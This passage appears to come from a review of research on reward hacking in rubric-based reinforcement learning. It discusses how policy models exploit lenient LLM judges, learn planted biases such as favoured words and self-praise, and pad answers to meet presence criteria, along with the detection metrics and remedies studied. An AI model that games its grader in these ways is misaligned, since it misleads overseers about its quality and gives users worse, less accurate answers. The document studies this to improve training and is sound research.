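*exploitation rate* = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

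| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The researchers repeated the medical run under the weak judge with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so using a larger model evidently does not prevent the increase.

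This rate can rise even if the number of wrong credits doesn't. If the judge newly credits 60 criteria correctly and 40 wrongly between two checkpoints, the rate is 40%. If it later credits only 20 correctly and 40 wrongly, the rate rises to 67% because real progress has slowed. Progress did slow under the weak judge. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. But Mahmoud and colleagues also found more wrong credits as training went on, so slower progress doesn't fully explain the rising rate.

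They also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The scores are percentages:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The model trained on the weak judge lost 1.5 points after its peak, or 19% of its earlier gain, although the paper reports 25%. It still finished six points above its starting score, so training on the weak judge was useful before the decline. With only one run per judge, chance could explain some of the drop.

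### Six kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs into six types. The shares below are theirs or calculated from their totals, but the example criteria and answers are invented.

| Type | Share | Criterion | What the credited answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | 32.9% | Says that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels and names an alternative | That it can raise them, with no alternative |
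| Incomplete enumeration | 3.1% | Lists three symptoms of lithium poisoning | Two symptoms |
| Inferred content | 17.9% | Tells the user to have their lithium level tested | That doctors keep a close eye on people who take lithium |
| Missing supporting element | 16.6% | Warns against dehydration and explains why | The warning, with no reason |
| Concept substitution | 8.3% | States that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels | That ibuprofen can raise blood pressure |
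| Topical alignment | 21.1% | States that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels | That people on lithium should ask about painkillers |

In more than half of the cases (the two kinds of incomplete answer and the missing supporting element), the answer met only part of the criterion. Passing these answers is the rubric equivalent of treating partial support as full support. Unclear instructions can't be the cause, since every judge's prompt included an instruction to fail a criterion if any part of it was unmet.

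GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that these errors reflect general weaknesses of rubric judging.

The sorting method could also have made the mixes look alike. GPT-5.4, a panel member, wrote a one-sentence description of each failure, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano assigned the descriptions to types. GPT-5.4 saw the criterion and the judges' explanations, but not the answer. Its instructions presupposed that the training judge had been "fooled" and required the descriptions to leave out all subject matter, which would make those from medicine and science sound similar. The types also overlap. The published examples of inferred content and concept substitution both attribute the failure to the judge accepting "broad plausibility",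 and the lithium answer at the start of this discussion could fit either inferred content or topical alignment. The 21.1% is therefore a rough figure.

### Judges with a planted bias

The six types describe wrongly awarded credit but don't show which errors a model learns to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a known bias. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format. A four-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs.

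On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting the favoured words at around step 116 and self-praise at around step 478. Wang and colleagues found that a model discovers a bias sooner if good answers already tend to have the rewarded feature. Early in training, successful answers had slightly higher odds of containing the favoured words than unsuccessful ones (an odds ratio of 1.09), but only about half the odds of containing self-praise (0.53).

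An answer that meets a criterion nearly always mentions the criterion's subject, so by this reasoning a model should discover topical mention early. But six runs are weak evidence for a general rule, and none of them rewarded topical mention itself.

### Criteria that reward presence

A judge can be right to credit a mention if the criterion requires only a mention, as in "The response discusses treatment options for X." Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from their rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, made up 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%.

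The panel then compared the final medical model from the strong-judge run with the untrained model. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. These are the average ratings without rubrics, from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
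| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria the model met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the other criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, though not a higher proportion of false claims. The answers therefore got worse partly because they contained more claims. These are correlations, and nobody has yet trained a model on the same rubrics with more weight on errors.

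The ratings "without rubrics" still had criteria. The panel's instructions were to score conciseness as one of five qualities, count false claims, and rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The panel was therefore likely to mark down long answers, and no people rated the two models. On HealthBench's questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Even so, a better judge clearly helped. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

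### A stopping signal from the model itself

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. The model first writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in front of it. A program then calculates how probable the model finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

*gap* = average of (log probability per token without the rubric − log probability per token with it)

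The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the answers the model writes without the rubric become more like those it would write if it could see the rubric. The answers written with the rubric are a good target, since the panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when that model could see the criteria, about twice the highest score the weak-judge model reached without them.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's own reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was no help in deciding when to stop training.

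However, the gap can't show whether a rubric is bad. Under the strong judge in medicine, the gap kept narrowing until the last checkpoint, but when the panel graded without rubrics, it rated the final model worse than the untrained one.

### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel a stronger reference and not ground truth. They compared it with about 3,200 expert labels in each field, on answers that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had written:

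| Judge | Medicine, macro-F1 | Science, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

By this test, the strong training judge was as accurate as the panel, and the weak one was only four to six points less accurate. Panel members agreed with one another on 95 to 97% of criteria. The strong judge's exploitation rate may therefore be low partly because it tends to judge as the panel does, even when the panel is wrong.

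The exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on the true rate of wrong credits. It is a lower bound only if the three models don't share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the comparison covered 83 of another judge's confident errors, and the median verdict of three LLM judges repeated all of them. Having doctors label a sample of newly credited criteria would show how many of the panel's rejections are right.

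In a later study, *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a different reference judge. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers on HealthBench's hard questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak. At step 600, almost all the disagreements were over criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected, and the reverse made up at most 3.1% of the total. The two studies share an author and a source of training rubrics, so they aren't fully independent.

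### Weak judges and cheap judges

Leung and colleagues concluded from their citation benchmark that developers must calibrate a judge before using it as a reward, but don't need the most expensive one. Mahmoud and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The cheapest judge in the citation benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B, was the *strong* judge in the training runs. GPT-4o-mini was even cheaper to run, but it caused harm because it was inaccurate.

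The benefits of calibration in training are less certain, and Leung and colleagues didn't train a model. Lowering all of a lenient judge's scores by the same amount has no effect under GRPO, because the judge still ranks the same answers in the wrong order and its selection error doesn't change. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports that correcting a cheap judge's scores removed its general leniency but couldn't add distinctions the judge had never made.

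Calibration also relies on answers written before the model has adapted to the judge. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's and Claude's scores widened from 29 to 44 points during training. A developer would have to recheck the judge on new answers as training goes on.

Leung and colleagues also advise developers to focus on false rejection, the more common error in their benchmark. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) argues that false acceptance is worse in a training reward because it can reinforce bad answers, while false rejection only withholds credit from good ones. The training runs are consistent with that argument but don't prove it, because GPT-4o-mini made more errors of both kinds than GPT-OSS-120B.

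Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for cheap judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models with up to twelve different judges on medical, legal and financial rubrics. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored, on average, within one point of those trained with the best judge tested. Gemma cost $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 would have cost $133.20. However, they picked Gemma after seeing the results and never trained a model with Claude as the judge.

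Agreement with frontier models only partly predicted which judge would work best. On the full HealthBench test, Grok 4.20 had a lower F1 than GPT-OSS-20B (0.71 versus 0.81), but the eight-billion-parameter model trained on its verdicts scored higher (0.46 versus 0.37). Training did fail with very poor judges. LFM2 24B's verdicts were right only about half the time, and the smallest model, trained on them, ended up writing answers about one token long. Qwen3 8B was right on 77% of criteria from the hard questions, yet a model trained on its verdicts scored 0.08 on those questions, half its score before training.

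These medical runs ended after about 100 steps of 120 prompts each, or 12,000 prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues used about 130 prompts per step, so the model they trained with a weak judge had gone through roughly 26,000 when its HealthBench score peaked. At step 100, that model was also still improving. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for reward hacking or try longer training. Their results show that a cheap judge can be good enough for a short run, and Mahmoud and colleagues' curves suggest the same.

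Some later studies help explain why a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B for ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true or false. Its verdicts became less accurate, but the trained models scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produce fewer ties, so GRPO has more differences to learn from. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on GPT-4o's labels to read verdicts from the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Used as a reward, these verdicts produced a better science model than the written verdicts of an eight-billion-parameter judge (0.643 against 0.594).

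Yang and colleagues' remedy changes the rubric instead of the judge. At each training step, a program leaves out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria, the same ones for every answer to a prompt, so that a shortcut that satisfies one criterion isn't always rewarded. Leaving out half of the criteria raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 28.2 to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4% in science. The science model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, because GPT-4o-mini kept crediting answers that Claude rejected.
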